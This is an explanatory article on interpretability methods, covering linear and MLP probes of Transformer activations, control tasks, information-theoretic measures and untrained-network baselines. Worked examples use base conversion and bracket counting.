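# Linear probes of Transformer activations as evidence for learned algorithms, and amnesic probing as a test of use

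## What is a linear probe, and what counts as a step of an algorithm?

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from a neural network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Probes are a tool of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls them the field's workhorse. Linguists have used them to look for parts of speech in language models, and more recently developers have used them as monitors that flag dangerous requests (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

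Researchers also use probes to support a bigger claim, that a network has learned a particular algorithm. They pick a task with a known algorithm, such as adding two numbers or converting a number to another base, and fit probes for the algorithm's intermediate values, such as carries or quotients. If the probes predict those values well, the network may have learned the algorithm. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on how the network stores information and partly on how much a linear fit can do by itself.

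### How a Transformer holds information

The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The choice matters for arithmetic, since 700 can enter as one token or as three (7, 0 and 0). A learned table turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which contains 512 numbers in the original base model. The network adds a second vector to mark the token's position, because nothing else in the original design represents word order.

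A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. For each query, it computes a comparison with the keys of the available positions, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. In most language models, the available positions are the current one and those before it. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function between two linear maps.

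Both parts add their output to what was already there. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

An activation is a vector, and the sequence of activations across layers at one token position is that position's residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at any layer as the original embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it.

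This matters for probing because an activation deep in the network can still contain a copy of the input, and the activation at one token can hold information about any earlier token that attention has brought in. After the last layer, a linear map turns the activation into a score for every possible next token.

### How a researcher fits a probe

To test whether a quantity z is readable at, for example, layer 4 on the last token of the prompt, researchers run the network on a few thousand prompts and save the activation h from that spot each time. They also calculate the true z for each prompt. Then they fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to z, usually by minimising the total squared error. If the target is a category instead of a number, the probe has a matrix W with one row per category, and softmax(Wh + b) gives a probability for each. The activations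 are called "frozen" because only the probe's own weights change during the fit.

A probe must be scored on examples that were not used to fit it. An activation may have several hundred coordinates, and a regression with that many weights can match a few hundred training examples perfectly even if the labels are noise. A common remedy is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. Darade and Thorat (2026) did this in *Represented Is Not Computed* for a small Transformer that they trained on base conversion.

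The usual score is accuracy for a classifier and R² for a regression. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of z. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a worse probe has a negative R². Researchers usually train and score probes at every layer and several token positions to map where the quantity is easiest to read.

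A probe's score is only partly a property of the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network and the data that trained the probe, and changing any of these can change the score. "Decodable" is therefore shorthand for "predictable from these activations, by this kind of probe, on new examples of this kind".

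### Where the method came from, and why it is linear

According to Belinkov, the first studies of this type appeared in 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which worked on image recognition. The paper compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each block to predict which of 1,000 classes a picture belonged to. The error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

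Later layers can be easier to read even though they contain no more information about the correct class, since each layer can only transform the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that networks rearrange information into a convenient form. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same sort of file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but people can quickly recognize a lion only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how convenient the form is, not how much information is present, and much of the confusion over probing results comes from mixing up the two.

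Alain and Bengio kept their probes linear for practical reasons. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Multi-layer probes lack that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them. A flexible probe may also work out the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found linear probes less prone to this than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Belinkov reports a contrary argument by Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of the information present. That is right for estimating information, but a powerful probe is a disadvantage when the claim is about steps that the network has worked out, because the probe may carry out those steps itself.

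The other reason is that every Transformer layer starts by applying a linear map to the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so a linear readout resembles the first thing that the network's own components do. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) build on this in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, proving that if a linear part of the network reads out a feature, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace in every context. To test what happens without a linear readout, they also trained a two-layer Transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output map. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs, the model learned a tidy circular code for the numbers, and the linear probe then worked too.

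The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because its definition of a relevant feature requires that a linear map can recover the feature. The experiment is more informative because it shows that a network can encode an answer and use it even when a linear probe mostly fails to recover it. Ordinary Transformers have a linear output map, which encourages a linear encoding of the final answer, but their feed-forward blocks are nonlinear and could use intermediate values encoded in other ways.

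Many researchers go further and assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks generally represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers using the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A large share of these simply assumed the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The strong version, that all features are linear, has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models represent the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are linear, is hard to refute but gives little assurance that any particular feature is linear.

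Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which the result depended on the choice of target. Probes on a Transformer trained on the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate when the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead. The two labelings differ only by whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot in general convert one into the other, because the conversion flips with every move. A poor score may therefore just mean that the network encodes the quantity in different terms from those the researcher chose.

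### Steps of an algorithm

An algorithmic intermediate is a value that a specified algorithm computes on the way from the input to the answer. Base conversion makes a good example, because every step has an exact value. Take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from zero at the right. Darade and Thorat use the standard formula for the digit at that position:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

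The brackets mean "round down", and "mod B" means "take the remainder after dividing by B". Let N = 700, B = 16 and D = 1. First raise the base to the power of the position: 16¹ = 16. Divide, and 700 / 16 = 43.75. Round down to 43. Finally, 43 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16, so the digit is 11. This checks out, since 700 = 2 × 256 + 11 × 16 + 12. The other two digits come from the same steps:

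| Step | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| N / B^D | 700 | 43.75 | 2.73 |
| Rounded down | 700 | 43 | 2 |
| Remainder after dividing by B | 12 | 11 | 2 |

A researcher could test whether a network follows this procedure by fitting one probe per row, over many combinations of N, B and D, and checking which layers and positions give good scores. If the probes can read the power early, the quotient later and the digit last, the staged algorithm starts to look plausible.

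The word "specified" in the definition matters, because other procedures give the same digits. One takes the remainder first. Dividing 700 by 256 leaves 188, and 188 / 16 = 11.75, which rounds down to 11, so 43 never comes up. Another divides by 16 repeatedly and keeps the remainders, which produces 43 but never requires calculating 256. A network could also memorise a large table and have no intermediate values. A successful probe for 43 fits some of these procedures better than others, but it cannot by itself identify which one the network uses.

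The rows also differ in how much a good score would mean. The unrounded and rounded quotients are never more than 1 apart, so when quotients are in the hundreds, a regression that predicts one will predict the other nearly as well, and a high R² is little evidence about whether the network rounds. The last row is the answer itself. The network is trained to produce it through a linear output map, so a probe near the end would very likely find it.

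N, B and D also determine all four values. Any activation that still holds these three inputs therefore contains the information needed to compute every step of every algorithm for the task. A probe adds evidence only if it shows that a step is available in a form that the inputs alone would not provide.

### Three separate questions

A good probe score for an intermediate value of an algorithm can lead researchers to make three claims that need different evidence: that a probe can decode the value, that the network learned to compute it during training, and that the network's output depends on it. Darade and Thorat complain that researchers often conflate similar questions, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) makes the same complaint about interpretability claims that rest on decoding alone.

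A probe's score on held-out data measures only how well it can decode a property from the network's activations. Finding out what training contributed requires comparisons, for example with an untrained copy of the network or with a probe that sees only the inputs. Testing whether the network depends on the property requires intervening while the network runs. Amnesic probing does this by erasing the decoded property and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

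An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A network takes a number N from 0 to 999 and reports only the rightmost digit of N in base 16, so for 700 it should answer 12. Attention copies the three decimal digits of N to the last token, where the activation holds them as three separate numbers. A researcher fits a linear probe to that activation for the quotient ⌊N/16⌋, which is 43 for 700.

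The probe will predict the quotient almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.9997. N is 100 times the first digit plus 10 times the second plus the third, so N/16 is a weighted sum of the digits, which a linear probe can compute. But the trained network holds only copies of the three digits and no quotient, so the division takes place in the probe's weights. The network can also find the remainder without the quotient. Dividing 100 by 16 leaves 4, and dividing 10 by 16 leaves 10, so for N = 700 the network can compute 4 × 7 + 10 × 0 + 0 = 28 and reduce that to 12, without using the quotient 43.

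In a second version, the network was first trained to output quotients, then retrained to output the rightmost digit by the remainder method. Because of the earlier training, it still writes 43 into the residual stream, but no later layer reads the value, so it doesn't affect the output. In a third version, the network calculates 700 − 16 × 43 = 12. Overwriting the 43 with 42 in that network changes the result to 28, which isn't a valid digit in base 16. The output depends on the quotient only in this third version, but the probe would score about equally well on all three.

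A network's output can also depend on a value that a linear probe can barely decode. This would be true of the last network if it stored its quotient in a nonlinear code, as the modular-division model did with its answers.

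## How much of a probe's score is the probe's own work?

Even a linear probe can itself divide a number by 16 when the activation holds the number's digits. More flexible probes can compute far more. The usual one is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has one or two layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the prediction. With enough units and training examples, an MLP can learn almost any task from activations that still identify the input.

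*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed PatchTST, a Transformer for time series such as electricity use, for quantities with fixed formulas, including the volatility of the readings. MLP probes reached their best scores at the embedding layer, before the Transformer had processed anything. The embedding was only a projection of the raw readings, so the MLP probes could undo it and apply the formulas themselves. Linear probes scored about 30% to 42% at the embedding layer, where guessing gives 25%, and gained between 2.9 and 34.5 percentage points at the feed-forward layer. A researcher who looked only at the MLP scores might have concluded that the network calculated volatility before its first layer.

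Flexible probes can also memorise their training data. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 MLP probes ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 95% of the time on training data, but 426 of them did so less than 10% of the time on new examples. Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of memorising, but not whether a probe has memorised a label for each word, since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

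### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers instead of attention, for parts of speech. Their data was the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might become an adverb. The draw follows the frequencies of the real tags.
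2. Relabel the data, giving every occurrence of a word its random tag regardless of the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this score from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. A probe can only learn them word by word, and for a word missing from its training data it has to guess. These are the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in per cent:

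| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1 (one hidden layer, 1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

An ELMo activation has 1,024 coordinates, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the large MLP has over a million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. But even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, left the large MLP's selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units instead raised selectivity considerably, with almost no loss of accuracy.

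The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP itself had combined separate signs of a plural and a proper noun. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that more accurate probes should mislead researchers less overall. That may be right for tagging, but Hewitt and Liang's worry is more serious for the steps of an algorithm, because such a step combines separately stored values.

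### What the control score leaves out

A probe can learn random tags only if the activation still shows which word it came from. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags at ELMo's first recurrent layer and 65.2% at the second. They concluded that word identity was harder to read at the second layer.

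Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the dependence directly on GPT-2, a Transformer language model. Besides ordinary probes, they tried a method with no separate classifier. They put 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and had GPT-2 itself output the tag, with its own weights fixed. They then repeated the control task on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights:

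| Probe | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random weights | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| MLP | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Linear | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

If the control score measured only the probe, the first two columns would match. With random weights, prompting scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%. This suggests that prompting contributes little to its own score, yet selectivity makes it look like the probe that contributes the most. Selectivity is thus a reasonable way to compare probes on one set of activations, but it is much harder to interpret across layers or networks.

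Control tasks transfer badly to arithmetic. If each digit gets a random label, there are only ten labels to memorise, which almost any probe can do. If each whole problem gets a random label and the test problems are new, no probe can beat guessing. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They left out control tasks because none of their test words appeared in the training data, so memorising would not have helped. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used control tasks on targets of this kind, and selectivity came out higher than the real probe's score, which can only happen when the control probe scores below zero.

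A clean control result can therefore be weak evidence that the network did the computation. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track how deeply brackets were nested, then fitted control probes to labels shuffled between sequences. The control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, where position alone gives 0.2423, and the real probes reached 1.000. But nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. As Jiang points out, it is easy to read from any activation that contains those counts, since a linear probe can do the subtraction. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between counts and depth, so the control cannot show whether the network or the probe did the subtraction, and a probe that divides copied digits by 16 would pass the same kind of control.

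The idea still works if the control preserves a specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control.

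### Every layer can hold the answer

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information an activation contains about a target, the obvious measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target T, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activation R is known. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, a probe that extracts the answer is no different from one that learns the task.

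The data-processing inequality then limits what any probe can discover. A network computes R from its input X and nothing else, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X).

Processing an input can lose information about the target but cannot add any. If different inputs always produce different activations, each activation identifies its input, so the activations contain as much information about the target as the inputs do. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a Transformer language model, always produces different activations for different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved this for the last-token activations of standard decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for text generation. With ordinary random initialisation and training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same last-token activation is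 zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no such matches.

Suppose an algorithm computes the quotient ⌊N/16⌋ as an intermediate step, where N is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 999. The quotient has about 5.97 bits of uncertainty, and knowing N, or any activation that identifies N, removes all of it. A single token position can gain information about the quotient as attention brings in other tokens, but not after it has received the whole problem. On this definition, it then makes no sense to say that information about the quotient "appears" three layers later.

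The quotient can still become easier or harder for a probe to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a proper definition of ease. In their experiments, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech, since they identify the word as well as its context. But in six of eleven languages, the best MLP probes did worse on BERT than on fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. By the inequality, BERT's activations cannot contain less information, so the probes must have failed to extract some of it.

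### Putting a number on ease

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be predicted from activations. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits she needs.

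In the online version of this scheme, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She and Bob have no trained probe for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. With 45 tags, that is about 5.5 bits. Both then train the same probe on the first block and use its predictions to encode the second. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one at 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

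L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Voita and Titov ended the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, up to 100%. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for them in the early blocks, so the code reflects the whole learning curve as well as the final accuracy.

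"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tested code length on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task with a two-layer MLP. At ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest, absurdly, that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. At that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten.

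Description length is a better measure than accuracy, and using it removes most of the need to adjust the probe's size. It helps less with simple arithmetic. A probe that divides three copied digits by 16 has only three weights and a constant to learn, so a few examples are enough and the description is short. A short description shows that the quotient is easy to obtain from the activation, but not whether the network's computation made it easy.

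Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, approached ease by limiting who is allowed to read the data. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve when predicting Y from X. Usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

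I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and R² times the variance of Y if V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size. The R² of a linear probe therefore measures usable information for a predictor that can only take weighted sums.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can get the same information from the ciphertext as from the plain text, but other readers can use it only after decryption. Similarly, a network's computation can make information usable to its later layers.

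A linear probe's success is stronger evidence of the network's own work when the target is further from a weighted sum of the inputs. In base conversion, for example, the three decimal digits of N completely determine both the quotient and the remainder when N is divided by 16. A linear regression on those digits predicts the quotient almost perfectly, but its R² for the remainder is close to 0 because the remainder keeps wrapping around. If a linear probe reads the remainder well at some later layer, the network must have computed something nonlinear before that layer, since the probe itself is linear. Reading the quotient well is much weaker evidence, because a linear regression could already do so from the input digits.

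Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the same theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information, and that choosing a family of probes is a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Their method gives the probe a baseline, such as the original word embedding, and measures what the activation adds. Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa, but supplying the embedding to the probe showed that only the information already available from the embedding faded.

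### Linear or nonlinear probes?

The theory does not determine which family of probes to use. Linear probes compute less themselves, but they can miss values stored in a highly nonlinear code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that such a code can have high total information but low usable information. Hewitt and Liang may have found an example in ELMo. On the task of finding the word on which another word depends grammatically, a one-layer MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and the simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. However, the MLP's selectivity was −0.7, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from ELMo.

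The evidence from arithmetic looks stronger, but it does not establish that models store values nonlinearly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at predicting the result of each step in a model's written-out calculations, while MLP, logistic and circular probes reached between 80% and 90% at the best layers. However, a logistic probe is normally a linear classifier, with a separate row of weights for each possible answer. The linear probe's poor performance may therefore show only that the values do not lie along a line, and not that a linear classifier cannot recover them.

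Suppose a network places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. A linear regression predicts the digit from its position along a single line through the circle, and its R² is only about 0.63. A linear classifier can give each digit its own direction and identify all ten perfectly. A researcher who tried only the regression might conclude that the activations didn't encode the digit, or that decoding it required an MLP. Trying both kinds of linear probe takes little effort and avoids this mistake.

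An MLP probe is still useful as a check. Jiang trained a small four-layer Transformer to output which bracket was open. At the third layer, the linear probe's accuracy for that bracket was 0.961 and the MLP's was 0.969, so the choice of probe made little difference. If an MLP does much better than a linear probe, the network may store the value nonlinearly, or the MLP may be computing the value itself. Fitting the same MLP to the raw inputs helps to distinguish these explanations.

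*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At an early layer, an MLP probe found more spatial signal than a linear probe, scoring 0.214 on the paper's scale. The same MLP scored 0.218 on a list of the words in the text, without their order. Its advantage over the linear probe was therefore not evidence of a hidden nonlinear code, and it disappeared by layer 10.

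## How much can a probe read from a network that has learned nothing?

Fitting a probe to the raw inputs shows what the probe can do without the network. An untrained baseline adds the network's architecture but not its training. Researchers give the network random weights, fit the same probe to its activations and compare the score with the trained network's. If the two scores are close, training contributed little to what the probe measures.

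Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Their MLP probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. These are the accuracies at the first recurrent layer, in per cent, next to a rule that gives each word its most common tag:

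| Task and labelled data for the probe | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech, 1% of data | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 1% of data | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within 3 points of the trained one on part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. With 1% of the data, there were too few combinations for the probe to memorise, and the untrained network scored below the simple rule.

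### Why random weights preserve information

A random layer scrambles its input but rarely destroys it. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation x by a random square matrix A. Such a matrix is invertible with probability 1, so for any probe weights w,

w·x = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax).

A linear probe can therefore read from Ax whatever it could read from x, with different weights. If A has fewer rows than columns, Ax loses some information, but different inputs still tend to stay apart. A suitably scaled random projection to 1,024 coordinates typically changes the squared distance between two inputs by about 4%.

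Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts produce different activations at a Transformer's last token, even before training, although the network's nonlinear parts could in principle merge inputs. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only for weights that random initialisation has probability zero of choosing. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the activations.

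Residual connections help a probe read the input from an untrained network, because the original embedding remains a term in every later activation. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that without residual connections and feed-forward parts, attention layers rapidly make all token positions alike. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found a milder effect in complete untrained Transformers. After 12 layers, the last-token activations of unrelated inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.46, mostly because random feed-forward parts push activations in a common direction. Residual connections slow this drift. The drift also does little harm to a linear probe, because the probe's constant term can cancel the part that all activations share.

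Attention then carries information to later positions. In an untrained network, the comparisons between queries and keys are all close to zero, so each position gives roughly equal weight to itself and every earlier position. Take a three-digit number with one token per digit and embeddings x₁, x₂ and x₃. Ignoring rescaling and the feed-forward parts, the first layer adds a random linear map of

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) / 3

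to the last position. This average reveals which digits occur but not their order, so 700 and 070 look the same. Position vectors don't help here, since they add the same constant for every number.

The second layer averages positions that already contain running averages. The first digit is in all three of those averages, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, while the last digit is in only one, so the resulting mixture is proportional to 11x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃. The last position still has x₃ itself and the equal mixture from the first layer. These are three independent combinations of three unknowns, and because different random maps produced them, a linear probe can in principle separate them and recover each digit.

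Two random layers can thus bring a whole number to the last token, where a linear probe can divide it by 16. The signals may be faint, so the probe may need many examples, but the network needs no training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reported a related effect in an untrained Transformer with no position vectors. A score for how closely the similarity between activations follows token order rose from 0.39 at the embeddings to at least 0.84 from the first attention layer onwards. Attention at neighbouring positions averages almost the same tokens, so their activations are similar.

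### What one token gives away

Tokenisation can make a quantity decodable before the first layer. Suppose each digit d from 0 to 9 is one token with embedding e_d, and choose any function f of the digit. A linear probe reads f perfectly if some weight vector w satisfies

w·e_d = f(d) for d = 0, 1, …, 9.

These are ten equations with one unknown per coordinate of the embedding. If the ten embeddings are linearly independent, a solution always exists. Stacking the embeddings as the rows of a matrix E gives one:

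w = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹f.

Ten random vectors with at least ten coordinates are linearly independent with probability 1. A linear probe on random embeddings can therefore read a digit's parity, its square, its remainder after division by 3 or the number of letters in its English name, each with an R² of 1. The LSTM experiment shows the same effect for words. Zhang and Bowman's probe tagged 90.2% of words correctly from untrained embeddings, almost exactly the accuracy of the most-common-tag rule.

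A number split into digits gives away less. From three digit embeddings, a linear probe can compute any sum of the form

g₁(d₁) + g₂(d₂) + g₃(d₃),

where each g is an arbitrary function of one digit. This covers the number N and very nearly the quotient ⌊N/16⌋. It also covers the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which depend only on the last digit. But for the remainder after division by 16, the best sum of this kind has an R² of only about 0.02 over the numbers 0 to 999.

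If each of those thousand numbers is a single token instead, the derivation applies to whole numbers. A linear probe can read the remainder after division by 16 perfectly from random embeddings with at least 1,000 coordinates. With 512 coordinates, a regression can still fit about half of the remainder's variance. These results hold only for numbers in the probe's training set, because the random embedding of a new number is unrelated to the others. In base conversion, a random split of the problems will often put the same N in both the training and test sets, paired with different bases or positions. Keeping all problems with the same N in one set prevents the probe from benefiting from this overlap.

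### Random layers also compute

Even when a linear probe reads a nonlinear function of the inputs, the nonlinear step need not be something the network learned, because random feed-forward layers are nonlinear too. Take two bits a and b and ask whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b gives the answer. If a neuron happens to compute max(0, a + b − 1), however, the answer is

a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1),

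which a linear probe can read. The neuron doesn't have to be this exact one. Two bits have only four possible combinations, so a constant, a, b and any fourth feature that is not a weighted sum of those three are enough to express every function of the two bits.

Larger problems need far more features. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested addition modulo 199, with one token per number. They left a two-layer Transformer at its random weights and trained only the output map, which amounts to a linear probe on the final activation. The space of functions on pairs of numbers has 39,601 dimensions, one per pair, and adding a function of the first number to a function of the second covers only 397 of them. The network's activations had 1,024 coordinates, far too few to cover the rest. The probe got 47.9% of the training pairs right but only 0.4%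 of new pairs, where guessing gives 0.5%.

The same untrained network did better on some other tasks. The trained output map reached 27.3% on adding ten-digit numbers and 92.3% on deciding whether a string of brackets was balanced, the same bracket score as a fully trained Transformer of the same size. Equal attention to all earlier tokens already provides the proportions of opening and closing brackets, which probably explains much of the untrained network's score on that task.

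Linear probes cannot read some algorithmic steps from an untrained network. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied Transformers that follow a chain of links from one node to the next, and fitted a linear probe for the node reached after each hop. In an untrained copy, every probe's accuracy was within 0.008 of chance. Each hop requires looking up the result of the previous one, which averaging the prompt does not do. An untrained baseline at chance shows that the architecture and tokenisation alone do not explain a high score in the trained network.

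### Testing against many random networks

A probe may score differently on two untrained networks that differ only in their random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared pairs of randomly initialised networks for brain recordings. The probe scores within a pair differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes a statistical test against many randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for testing so many locations. For a probe, the proposed test has three steps:

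1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score, T_obs.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times, fit a new probe each time, and record the scores T₁, …, T_B.
3. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five random networks match the trained one, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

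The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomly reinitialised networks for each. In the first task, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over all the words. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the reinitialised networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over those networks grew towards the later layers and a test with 1,000 examples may miss a real difference. But a probe can predict sentiment fairly well even from an untrained network, because an average of random word vectors still indicates which words occurred, and words like "awful" reveal a lot about a review.

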